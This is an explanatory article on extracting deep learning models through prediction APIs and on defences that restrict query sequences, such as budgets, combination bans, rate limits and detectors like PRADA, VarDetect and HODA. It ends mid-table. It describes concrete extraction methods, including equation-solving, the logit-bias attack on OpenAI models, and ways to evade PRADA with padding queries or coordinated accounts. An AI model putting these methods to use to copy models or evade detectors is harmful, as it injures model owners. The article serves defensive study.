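# Protecting deep learning models from copying by restricting the sequences of queries they answer

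## How a model's answers give it away

Model extraction means building an exact or approximate copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The owner keeps the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, on a private server. The extractor doesn't break into the server and uses only the answers it gives any user. The main targets are deep learning models, which are networks of many layers that are expensive to train and that companies often sell by the query.

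Some defences restrict the query sequence, which is the ordered record of all the queries a client has sent and the answers it received. The client is the person or organisation behind the queries, whether they use one account or thousands. A service can limit the length of the sequence, refuse certain combinations of queries, or stop answering a client that appears to be copying the model.

### Answers as training data

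A prediction interface, or API, accepts an input and returns the model's output. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "school bus", or a list of probabilities, one for each class. A language model takes text and returns text. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported that the commercial services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise probabilities along with the label.

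Training a classifier normally requires inputs paired with correct outputs, and the outputs are often the more expensive part because people have to supply them. A client with unlabelled pictures can instead get labels by sending the pictures to someone else's classifier. The model that the extractor trains on these pictures and labels is called the surrogate model. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains why this works: the owner obtained the model by running a learning algorithm, so an extractor should be able to obtain a reasonable one the same way, using the original to label the data.

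A language model produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it, so an answer of a few hundred words gives a surrogate several hundred such examples to imitate.

The same procedure is also used legitimately, under the name distillation, to train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes it as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one without losing accuracy. Distillation is ordinary engineering when the owner permits it and a form of model extraction when the owner doesn't, but the training step is the same in both cases. *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* (Asokan) even suggests that deriving models from other people's models may become a desirable business. A provider therefore has to judge who is sending queries and why, which is rarely clear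 from a single query.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two aims that extractors may have for a copy, task accuracy and fidelity. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on an input from the task. Fidelity is the probability that it gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct.

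Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the difference between fidelity and accuracy with crosses and dots on a sheet of paper, which the original model separates with a straight line. Suppose the line puts four of twenty points on the wrong side. A surrogate whose line has a slightly different angle but divides the points the same way has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. Another surrogate that gets all twenty points right has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 80%, because it disagrees with the original about the four points that the original gets wrong.

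A client who only wants to stop paying for the service would prefer the more accurate copy. Someone preparing an attack on the original, for example by looking for inputs that fool it, would prefer the more faithful copy because they need it to reproduce the original's mistakes as well. The most faithful copy possible is functionally equivalent to the original, meaning that it gives the same answer on every possible input. Extractors have achieved this for some small models by solving for the parameters directly.

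Training a surrogate does not copy a model that closely. Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely models agree when trained repeatedly on the same labelled data from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. Even when they fixed both the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that only small hardware irregularities varied, the models agreed on 93.7% of test pictures. With neither fixed, they agreed on 93.4% of test pictures and 60.2% of random inputs.

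Accuracy takes far fewer queries. In another experiment, the same team gave the extractor a classifier's training pictures without their labels. The extractor queried the classifier on only a few of them and used a method called MixMatch to learn from the rest. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 250 queries produced a surrogate with 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the original. Training on 250 answers alone reached 79.3%. Access to the original's own training pictures is a generous assumption in the attacker's favor, but the result still suggests that a limit of thousands of queries isn't automatically safe.

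### Labels and probabilities

A service that returns a hard label gives only the most likely class. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs "cat". The probabilities might be 98% cat for the first, and 51% cat and 47% dog for the second. The surrogate can learn from these probabilities, but not from the hard labels, that the second photograph lies close to the decision boundary between cat and dog, where a small change to the input flips the answer.

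For a simple model the gain is easy to calculate. Logistic regression assigns an input *x* to one of two classes with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)), where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are the parameters. Rearranging gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*.

Each answer with a probability gives the extractor a linear equation in the unknown parameters. With only a label, the extractor learns whether *w*·*x* + *b* is positive or negative, which rules out some parameter values but leaves infinitely many others. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction from labels alone took roughly 50 times as many queries as extraction from probabilities for two-class linear models, and 100 times as many for models with several classes.

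Deep networks do not reduce to a handful of equations, but here too probabilities usually help. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, built surrogates of five image classifiers, once from full probabilities and once from labels. The figures are accuracies on each classifier's own task:

| Original's task | Classes | Original | Surrogate from probabilities | Surrogate from labels |
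|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species (CUBS) | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Retina scans (Diabetic5) | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the loss to the number of classes, because a label alone leaves out more information when there are more classes. This explanation fits the first two rows but fits the others poorly. The traffic-sign surrogate lost less than a point with 43 classes, while the CIFAR10 surrogate lost more than 17 points with ten.

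Removing less detail from a model's answers gives less protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attacks, and Jagielski and colleagues saw almost no difference when a classifier with 1,000 classes returned only its five highest probabilities. Shortening the answers mostly raises the number of queries needed to copy the model, so whether it protects the model depends on how many queries the service will answer.

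### Where the queries come from

The extractor also has to choose what to ask, and this choice largely determines what a defence can notice.

One approach is to create inputs near the model's decision boundaries. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a rough surrogate on the original model's answers to a small set of representative inputs. They used the surrogate to find the directions in which the output was changing, altered the inputs in those directions, queried the original again and retrained. Surrogates trained on pure random noise had not learned. The team cared more about the boundaries than about accuracy because it wanted inputs that would fool the original. Of the deceptive inputs built with its surrogate, 84.24% fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service.

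This technique is less impressive as a way to get a useful replacement model. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, reports that such copies are much less accurate than copies made by other methods, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says the technique succeeds only on small datasets. Later attacks trained a second network to generate the queries. According to the 2023 paper, these attacks need millions of queries, while attacks that use ordinary pictures need thousands.

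The other approach is to query the model with ordinary pictures. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz showed in *Knockoff Nets* (2019) that an extractor can send images from a public pool, unrelated to the original's training data, and still obtain a copy that performs well. They made a reasonable copy of a popular commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses querying with an auxiliary dataset and training on the returned probabilities as a standard test case.

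Atli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection covering 1,000 categories. In their main runs, the copies recovered 75% to 97% of the originals' accuracy. The traffic-sign copy reached 94.8%, although the ImageNet categories did not overlap with the traffic-sign classes.

This copying has limits. When the team used retina scans to query the other four classifiers, the surrogates scored between 3.9% and 41.9%, so the pool of queries needs some variety. The originals and surrogates had also both started from publicly available pre-trained networks. When the original was a smaller traffic-sign classifier with a different design and no pre-training, it scored 91.5% and the surrogate only 54.5%.

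Manufactured inputs can leave a statistical trace that a defence could use, such as unusual distances between one query and the next. Ordinary pictures leave a fainter trace, and an extractor who has pictures of the kind the service is meant to classify may leave none.

### What is at stake

The obvious loss to a model's owner is money. An extractor avoids much of the cost of gathering and labelling data, hiring people who can train a model, and running the computation. The queries can be very cheap by comparison. At $0.50 per thousand, the lowest price Google allowed model owners to charge in 2016, 100,000 queries would have cost $50.

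An extractor gains less from its queries when the original is far more accurate than anything the extractor could build without them. Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy an image classifier trained on one billion proprietary pictures. After about 130,000 queries, their surrogate placed the correct class among its top five guesses 86.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the same network trained on public labels and 97.2% for the original.

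A spam or fraud filter works less well once the people it is supposed to catch can study a copy at leisure. A copy can also leak information about private training data. Owners have a legal reason to guard a model too, since trade-secret law generally protects only what its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

Providers of language models also argue, as they did in response to the distillation campaigns of 2026, that a copy may inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible because a surrogate learns from the answers its maker collects, and somebody collecting solutions to programming problems will record few refusals of dangerous requests. Any separate filters and account monitoring stay on the provider's servers. But the surrogate's maker can add safeguards, and the extra danger depends on how far the copy exceeds models that anyone can already download.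 The argument also serves the providers' commercial interest in preventing copying.

### Where a service can restrict a sequence

A service can intervene at five points:

- It can limit the number of queries it answers. A query budget sets the number of queries, or the amount of information, that a client may have before the service stops or changes its answers.
- It can examine the distribution of the queries. An observational defence analyses their statistics to decide whether to keep answering. It has to do so without turning away too many benign clients, those who use the answers for their intended purpose and are not building a copy.
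- It can keep a running estimate of the cumulative information a client has obtained. A thousand near-identical pictures may reveal little about a model, while a thousand varied ones reveal a lot, and a simple count treats them alike.
- In a conversation with a language model, it can restrict the order and content of the turns. A request that is harmless as an opening question may deserve a different response after what the client has already asked.
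- It can group accounts. The other limits lose their force if an extractor spreads its work over coordinated accounts, many accounts run by one client so that each one's sequence looks small or ordinary.

Restrictions on query sequences are meant to keep an extractor from collecting enough answers to copy the model. Watermarking doesn't prevent copying, but it helps the owner prove the theft afterwards. Adding noise to individual answers makes each one a poorer training example, but also makes it less useful to any client who wants a precise answer. A restriction on the sequence can leave answers intact until a client's accumulated queries give a reason to intervene.

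## Limits on how many queries are answered, and in which combinations

The simplest query budget gives each client a fixed number of answers. How well this protects a model depends on how many answers an extractor needs to make a useful copy, and for the smallest models very few are enough.

### A model copied in three queries

Consider a logistic regression model with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.5. A lender might use a model like this to predict from an applicant's income and debt whether they will repay a loan. An extractor who knows the type of model but none of its parameters sends three queries:

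| Input | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The last column shows the weighted sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, which we get by inverting the logistic function. At (0, 0) the sum is just *b*, so *b* is 0.5. At (1, 0) it is *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5, so *w*₁ is 2. At (0, 1) it is *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5, so *w*₂ is −1.

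The extractor can now work out every other answer without the service. For the input (3, 4), the sum is 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.924. Rounding hardly matters here, since the extractor gets 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498 instead of 2, −1 and 0.5 when it uses only the three decimal places in the table.

After the first two queries, the extractor would have known nothing about the second weight. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, so the extractor needs *d* + 1 equations. Tramèr and colleagues point out that *d* + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, as long as no equation follows from the others. They extracted models trained on several public datasets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested. At Google's prices, an average extraction would have cost less than ten cents.

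The amount of training data doesn't affect this count. A model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a thousand, if both have the same number of inputs. The queries also don't depend on earlier answers, so the extractor can send them all in one batch.

To prevent this, a service would have to limit each client to *d* queries in total. A lender whose model used 40 facts about each applicant could assess only 40 applicants, and nobody would pay for that. Returning labels without probabilities helps a little. If this multiplies the average number of queries by 50, as it roughly did for two-class linear models, the average rises from 41 to about 2,000, which would still have cost only about a dollar.

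### How the count grows

Neural networks have more parameters, and their equations are harder to solve. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a small network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 parameters, which sorted people into five categories using census data. They repeated the extraction with four different budgets and measured fidelity, both on held-out census records and on random inputs:

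| Queries | Queries per parameter | Fidelity on census records | Fidelity on random inputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Fidelity rises steeply at first as the number of queries increases, then almost levels off. Cutting the extractor's queries by nine tenths, from 11,125 to 1,112, would have lowered its fidelity on realistic inputs by less than two percentage points. Across several datasets, the team needed 5,410 queries on average to pass 99.9% fidelity with networks of this kind, and 54,100 to match the original on every input tested.

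Copying a model can also take fewer queries than the model has parameters. The same team copied a face classifier with 412,160 parameters using about 41,000 queries, and the copy's probabilities differed from the original's by roughly a thousandth. Each query revealed a lot because the answer contained 40 probabilities, one for each person the classifier could recognise.

Extractors of deep networks usually train a surrogate instead of solving equations, and their results vary too much between tasks for a single curve to fit. In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, a surrogate trained with 250 answers nearly matched the house-number classifier, but one trained with about 130,000 still fell far short of the classifier trained on a billion pictures.

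The effect of a fixed query limit depends largely on what data the extractor starts with. A limit of 50,000 queries would not have hindered the house-number extractor, who already had the original model's training pictures. It would have halved the number of answers available in Atli and colleagues' experiment and ruled out the attacks that need millions of artificial inputs. A fixed limit therefore works best against extractors with poor data, and it also works against those who need an exact copy of a fairly large model. It does little against someone who has good unlabelled data and will accept a close imitation.

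### Options that leak more together

A service's settings can make some queries far more revealing than others. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined two options available to every user of OpenAI's interface. They recovered the exact size of an internal layer in five OpenAI models, and the layer's contents in two of them.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the smallest *h* is 4,096.

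Suppose a model computed scores for three tokens from only two hidden numbers. Every set of three scores would be a point on the same plane in three-dimensional space, and two sets would normally be enough to determine that plane. With a real model, an extractor can collect sets of scores until every new one is a combination of the old ones. The number of independent sets is *h*. These sets also give the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates that can't be recovered from the scores.

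No production service that the team knew of returned all these scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities, for only the five most likely tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias, which let a client raise or lower the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens. Developers use this setting to steer a model's wording or restrict it to certain answers. A client could combine the two features to recover all the scores, because the bias could raise any token into the top five, and the interface would then return its log-probability.

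The team had OpenAI's permission for these experiments, and OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

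Extracting this matrix is much less than copying a language model. The matrix is only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. But the attack shows that the number of queries is a poor measure of exposure. Extracting ada's matrix took up to 20 million queries and cost $4, and the same number of ordinary queries, without log-probabilities and logit bias, would not have revealed it by this method.

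OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the team warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defences the team had suggested included a ban on using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, while allowing either alone. OpenAI had already imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped clients from combining log-probabilities with echo, an option that returned the prompt along with the answer. That combination had given clients log-probabilities for every token of a long prompt at once. These details describe the interfaces of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had retired ada, babbage and babbage-002 by the time the paper appeared.

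Banning the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues found that extraction was about ten times cheaper with both options than with logit bias alone. At that ratio, extracting babbage's matrix would have cost about $120 instead of $12. Without log-probabilities, their best method needed 3.7 queries for each score, compared with a quarter of a query with both options.

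Removing logit bias would have stopped every version of the attack, since all of them relied on it, but developers would have lost a useful tool. A milder alternative was to let clients forbid certain tokens without adjusting any scores, which would have kept some legitimate uses.

### Sums that expose a record

Computer scientists were already studying rules about which queries a client may combine in the 1970s, long before machine-learning services existed. The rules were for statistical databases, which hold records about individuals but are supposed to release only totals and averages. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* defines one approach, query restriction, as refusing some queries and answering the rest accurately. The alternative, perturbation, answers every query approximately.

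Suppose a database holds the salaries of four employees, A, B, C and D, and will only add up three salaries at a time. A user asks for all four possible totals, in thousands of dollars:

- A + B + C = 120
- A + B + D = 130
- A + C + D = 140
- B + C + D = 150

The last three totals add up to $420,000 and count the salaries of A, B and C twice each and D's three times. Subtracting twice the first total, or $240,000, leaves $180,000, which is three times D's salary. D therefore earns $60,000, although no single answer revealed anyone's salary.

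Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, used this pattern of sums to study how many queries it takes to expose a record. They also showed how much prior knowledge helps. In their example of a political fund-raising database, contributors from the sugar industry gave $120,000 in total and those from the Northeast gave $90,000. Each group had three members, and two contributors belonged to both. The Northeastern contributor outside the sugar industry knew its own gift was $60,000, so it could work out that the sugar company outside the Northeast had given $120,000 − $90,000 + $60,000 = $90,000.

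Large overlaps between queries make such subtractions easy, so Dobkin and colleagues limited the overlap. In their model, every query adds up exactly *k* records and no two queries share more than *r* records. If a user already knows *l* of the values, exposing another one takes at least

1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r*

queries. The reason is that all the other unknown values have to cancel out, so each of them must appear in at least two queries. The first query brings in *k* values, and each later query can repeat at most *r* of these.

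If each query covers 100 records and the user has no prior knowledge, the formula guarantees that exposing a record takes at least 100 queries when two queries can share only one record, but only at least two when they can share 99. A database that enforced the one-record limit and stopped each user after 99 queries would never reveal an exact record to a user who knew nothing beforehand and worked alone. Dobkin and colleagues also found a way to expose a record with 199 such queries if the database had at least 9,901 records, so the guaranteed minimum of 100 is within a factor of two of the number actually needed. With fewer than 5,050 records, no number of queries within the overlap limit would be enough.

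Querying a logistic regression model is much like asking a database for totals. If every input is 0 or 1, undoing the logistic function turns each answer into the sum of some of the weights plus the constant. The query (0, 0) in the earlier example returned the constant alone, like a database total over one person. A minimum query size would have ruled out that query.

But the rules that protect a database would make most prediction services useless. A lender under a strict overlap limit couldn't score two applicants who shared more than one characteristic. The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks either, because their answers aren't sums of their parameters and an attacker can build a surrogate without recovering any parameter exactly. Banning a combination of interface options is less restrictive, since clients can still submit any input.

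### What a refusal gives away

A service that refuses only dangerous queries can also reveal information through its refusals. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example with three secret numbers. The user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15. When the user then asks for the largest of the three, the auditor, the program that checks each query, refuses to answer.

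If a user knows that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest, the answer must be at least 5. An answer of 9 would be safe, because the user wouldn't know which of the three numbers was 9. Only an answer of 5 is dangerous, because then all three numbers must be 5. An auditor that refuses only dangerous queries therefore reveals all three numbers by refusing.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) describes a way to refuse queries without revealing anything about the secret data. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer using only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query, without looking at the secret data. The user has the same information and could predict a refusal, so the refusal tells them nothing new.

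In the example, a simulatable auditor has to consider every set of three numbers that adds up to 15. One of these sets is 5, 5 and 5, for which the largest number would reveal all three. The auditor therefore refuses to give the largest number whatever the real numbers are, so it also refuses users when the answer would have been harmless, as with 1, 5 and 9.

The same problem arises when a service protects a model. Suppose it refuses to answer queries on inputs close to the model's decision boundary, because such inputs are especially useful to an extractor. The extractor then learns from each refusal that the boundary is nearby.

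Carlini and colleagues found a version of this problem when they considered limiting logit-bias queries. Their attack needs at least *h* scores for each prompt, and a query can reveal about five, so allowing fewer than *h*/5 such queries per prompt should stop it. But if the service sets the limit at exactly *h*/5, a client can count the queries answered before the first refusal, multiply by five and obtain *h*, which is one of the values the service wants to keep secret. The service therefore has to choose a limit that doesn't depend on the model's actual size.

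This limit would have other practical problems. The service would have to store every prompt from every client. Coordinated accounts could split the queries among themselves unless all accounts shared one allowance, which would create a privacy risk. If the service refused a client's first query about a prompt, the client would learn that somebody else had been asking about it.

### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts the number of queries answered in each period, such as a minute or a day. Unlike a fixed budget, it doesn't limit the total. An extractor who needs 100,000 answers from an image classifier can get them in 10 days at 10,000 a day, or in 100 days at 1,000 a day.

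Without a limit, someone copying a model can send queries as fast as the service answers them. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that recognizes handwritten digits on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, most of it spent waiting for replies that took about a tenth of a second each. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the same attack would have taken about a week.

The effect is much larger on attacks that need many cheap queries. At 10,000 queries a day, 20 million queries take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, so such a limit could have seriously hindered the $4 extraction of ada's matrix. But a hundred coordinated accounts would have finished in 20 days. Carlini and colleagues also described ways to get more out of each query by making the model produce a longer answer. They measured their attacks in both queries and tokens because most services limit the number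 of queries but charge by the token. Limiting only the number of queries encourages attackers to ask for more in each one, which is a reason to limit information instead.

Delaying extraction has some value even if the attacker eventually succeeds. If a provider replaces its model every few months, a slow attacker ends up with a copy of an old one. The delay helps less when the old model is still good enough to sell.

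Raising the price of queries for everybody deters extractors who have a fixed budget and want the copy for something other than saving on queries, but it makes copying more attractive to heavy users of the service. Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018), in *MLCapsule*, gave Google's price for image analysis as $1.50 per thousand queries. If copying the model took 100,000 queries, they would have cost $150. A client who expected to send ten million queries would have paid $15,000, so copying the model first would have saved money if training and running the surrogate cost less than $14,850. If Google had charged ten times as much, the queries for extraction would have cost $1,500, but the client's ordinary bill would have risen to $150,000, and copying would have saved even more.

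These limits also work only if the model's owner can control every query. Hanzlik and colleagues studied models that run on the client's own computer, where the client could otherwise send unlimited queries for free. They proposed keeping the model in a protected area of the processor so that the owner could still enforce the limits. They built a prototype on Intel's version of this technology, SGX, but warned that a recent attack had made the current generation unsafe to use.

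Asokan judges that current attempts to prevent or slow down extraction are not effective. That is a fair assessment of rate limits against a patient extractor with many accounts, but they hinder a casual one more than it suggests. Their main weakness is that they ignore what a client is asking. A hospital that submits 10,000 scans a day and an extractor that submits 10,000 assorted pictures use up the same allowance, and a service can only tell them apart by examining the queries.

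## Testing whether a client's queries look like ordinary use

Researchers have built several observational defences, or detectors, for image classifiers since 2018. Each compares incoming queries with those expected from the service's customers. The detectors differ mainly in what they measure about a picture and how many pictures they need to reach a decision.

### Distances between queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed what they believed was the first general method for detecting the extraction of deep networks. PRADA measures how far each new picture is from the client's earlier ones, since an extractor who manufactures queries also controls the distances between them. It ignores what the pictures show. For images, they used the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

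The method handles an account's queries one at a time:

1. The model classifies the new picture as usual, say as a stop sign.
2. PRADA compares the picture with stored pictures from the same account that the model also classified as stop signs. It records the smallest distance.
3. It stores the new picture only if this distance is large enough, so that near-copies don't fill up the memory. The cut-off is the mean of the smallest distances among the stored pictures, minus one standard deviation.
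4. Once the account has more than 100 recorded distances, from all classes together, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
5. It flags the account if the result of the test falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between a benign client's pictures to roughly follow a bell curve, because the distances between random points in a cube are nearly normally distributed. An extractor who makes new pictures by altering old ones in steps of a fixed size instead produces the same distance over and over.

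The test is called Shapiro-Wilk. Its result, *W*, is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution and lower when they don't. For *n* distances sorted from smallest to largest,

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x̄* is the mean and the *a*ᵢ are constants that statisticians have tabulated for each *n*. Here are two lists of ten distances, far fewer than PRADA requires but enough to show the calculation:

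- Ordinary client: 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15
- Extractor: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 10, 12

The extractor started with a few real pictures, which gave the distances 9, 10 and 12, and made the other seven by moving existing pictures a distance of 4. The constants come in pairs with opposite signs, so the top of the fraction depends only on the gaps between the largest and smallest distances, the second largest and second smallest, and so on:

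| | Constant | Ordinary client | Extractor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest minus smallest | 0.574 | 10 | 8 |
| Second largest minus second smallest | 0.329 | 6 | 6 |
| Third pair | 0.214 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth pair | 0.122 | 2 | 0 |
| Fifth pair | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaps times constants, added up | | 8.81 | 7.64 |
| The same, squared | | 77.7 | 58.3 |
| Sum of squared deviations from the mean | | 78.0 | 88.9 |
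| *W* | | 0.996 | 0.656 |

With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA would let the first client continue and flag the second.

Juuti and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for German traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran four attacks. One, by Tramèr and colleagues, sends random images and then searches for the decision boundaries. Another is the attack by Papernot and colleagues that alters real pictures in small steps. The last two were their own: a version of Papernot's attack with larger steps, and an attack called COLOR that they ran only on traffic signs. The last four columns show how many queries the extractor had made when PRADA raised the alarm:

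| Classifier and threshold | False positives | Random images | Small steps | Larger steps | COLOR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the extractor changed its method. The first 100 digit queries and the first 430 traffic-sign queries were real pictures, and the first attack sent 5,000 random images before it began searching. At the lower thresholds, PRADA missed the larger steps on traffic signs because the distances they produced happened to resemble those between real signs.

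The false-positive rate in this table is the share of 50-query stretches of benign traffic that raised at least one alarm. The team simulated 30 benign clients with about 6,000 queries each. A client with 6,000 queries has 120 stretches, so a rate of 0.6% means an average of about 0.7 such stretches per client.

Some clients also set off more of these alarms than others. One simulated client was a self-driving car that photographs each sign 30 times as it approaches. The distances between its pictures are very small within each approach and large between approaches, so their distribution is nothing like a bell curve. A threshold of 0.94 raised so many false alarms for the car that Juuti and colleagues excluded it from the 0.1% figure. They concluded that it might not be possible to deploy PRADA reliably everywhere.

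The PRADA paper also considered an extractor who knows the method and its threshold, and who adds useless queries to make the distances look normal. It estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one. Suitable extra queries were hard to produce. Random noise, for instance, formed a separate peak in the distribution and didn't fool the test. But the extra queries would have added little to the extractor's bill. The Papernot attack on the digit classifier would have needed 14,274 of them on top of its 1,600, for a total of about $24 at Google's 2018 price of $1.50 per thousand. Coordinated accounts avoid even this expense, since PRADA looks at each account separately.

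### Extractors who send real photographs

PRADA detects traces of manufactured pictures, so it has little to detect when an extractor sends unrelated photographs from a public collection, as in *Knockoff Nets*. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) tested PRADA on both kinds of attack against a classifier for CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 500 queries, PRADA caught 96.7% of extractors who used Papernot's method, but only 4.4% and 1.6% of those who used photographs from two other collections.

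The extractors that PRADA missed were also more successful. When the original model answered 50,000 queries with probabilities, surrogates trained on the photographs were about 79% accurate, compared with 41% for Papernot's method and 94% for the original.

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, has the same weakness. It uses a network trained to recognise nearly identical pictures to count such pairs in an account's history. Attacks that keep altering the same few pictures produce many of these pairs. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues consider SEAT ineffective against an extractor whose photographs don't resemble one another.

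Atli and colleagues looked for a different signal after repeating the *Knockoff Nets* experiment. A benign client of a bird classifier sends pictures of birds, while this extractor sends pictures of all kinds of things, so the service could look for pictures unlike the model's training data. Existing methods for this did poorly, and the team trained a new network to separate the two kinds. It worked better, but it was trained on the same kind of pictures the extractor sent, and a real provider wouldn't know which collection an extractor would use. Later detectors try to do this using only the provider's own data.

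### Comparing queries with the training data

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents VarDetect, which first compresses each picture into 32 numbers using a network called a variational autoencoder. Pal and colleagues trained this network on the classifier's own training pictures and on noisy copies of them, and made it place the two groups in different regions. They found that other unfamiliar pictures tended to land near the noisy ones, so the provider doesn't need examples from extractors.

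The service then keeps each client's last 100 queries and compares them as a group with the training pictures. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from the similarity between two compressed pictures *z* and *z*′,

*K*(*z*, *z*′) = e^(−‖*z* − *z*′‖²/2σ²),

which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and VarDetect adds up the results for five values of σ. For two groups of pictures, the squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. With a single σ and two tight clusters, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when the clusters coincide and almost 2 when they are far apart.

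The tests used classifiers for clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. The extractors sent random noise, altered versions of real pictures, or photographs from ImageNet. Some benign clients sent pictures from classes the classifier had never seen, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. A threshold of 0.5 separated all the extractors from all the benign clients. At 0.25, VarDetect also flagged the benign clients that sent unfamiliar clothing and signs. At 1.0, it missed the extractors that sent ImageNet photographs on two of the three classifiers. A provider would therefore have to find a threshold within a fairly narrow range without knowing what the extractors were sending.

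Pal and colleagues then blocked every extractor who crossed a threshold of 0.25. This reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet extractor's surrogates from 81–94%, obtained with 100,000 queries, to 7–16%, which is close to guessing for the two classifiers with ten classes. Blocking was less effective against queries made from altered pictures. The clothing surrogate's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 75.5%, and 63% of the deceptive inputs built with it worked against the original, down from 69%. Attacks of this type start from genuine pictures, so the extractor presumably had some good training examples before being blocked.

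HODA uses copies of the model that the provider saves at several points during training. It runs each query through all the copies and checks how early the answer settled on the final one. Suppose there are five copies. If all five label a picture "dog", its hardness is 0. If, in order of saving, they label it "cat", "dog", "cat", "cat" and "cat", the answer settled at the third copy, and the hardness is 2. Pictures like those in the training data mostly have low hardness, but Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that extractors' pictures rarely did.

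HODA then counts how many of a client's queries fall at each level of hardness and compares the counts with normal ones, using one minus the correlation between them. A made-up example with 100 queries per client:

| Hardness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from normal |
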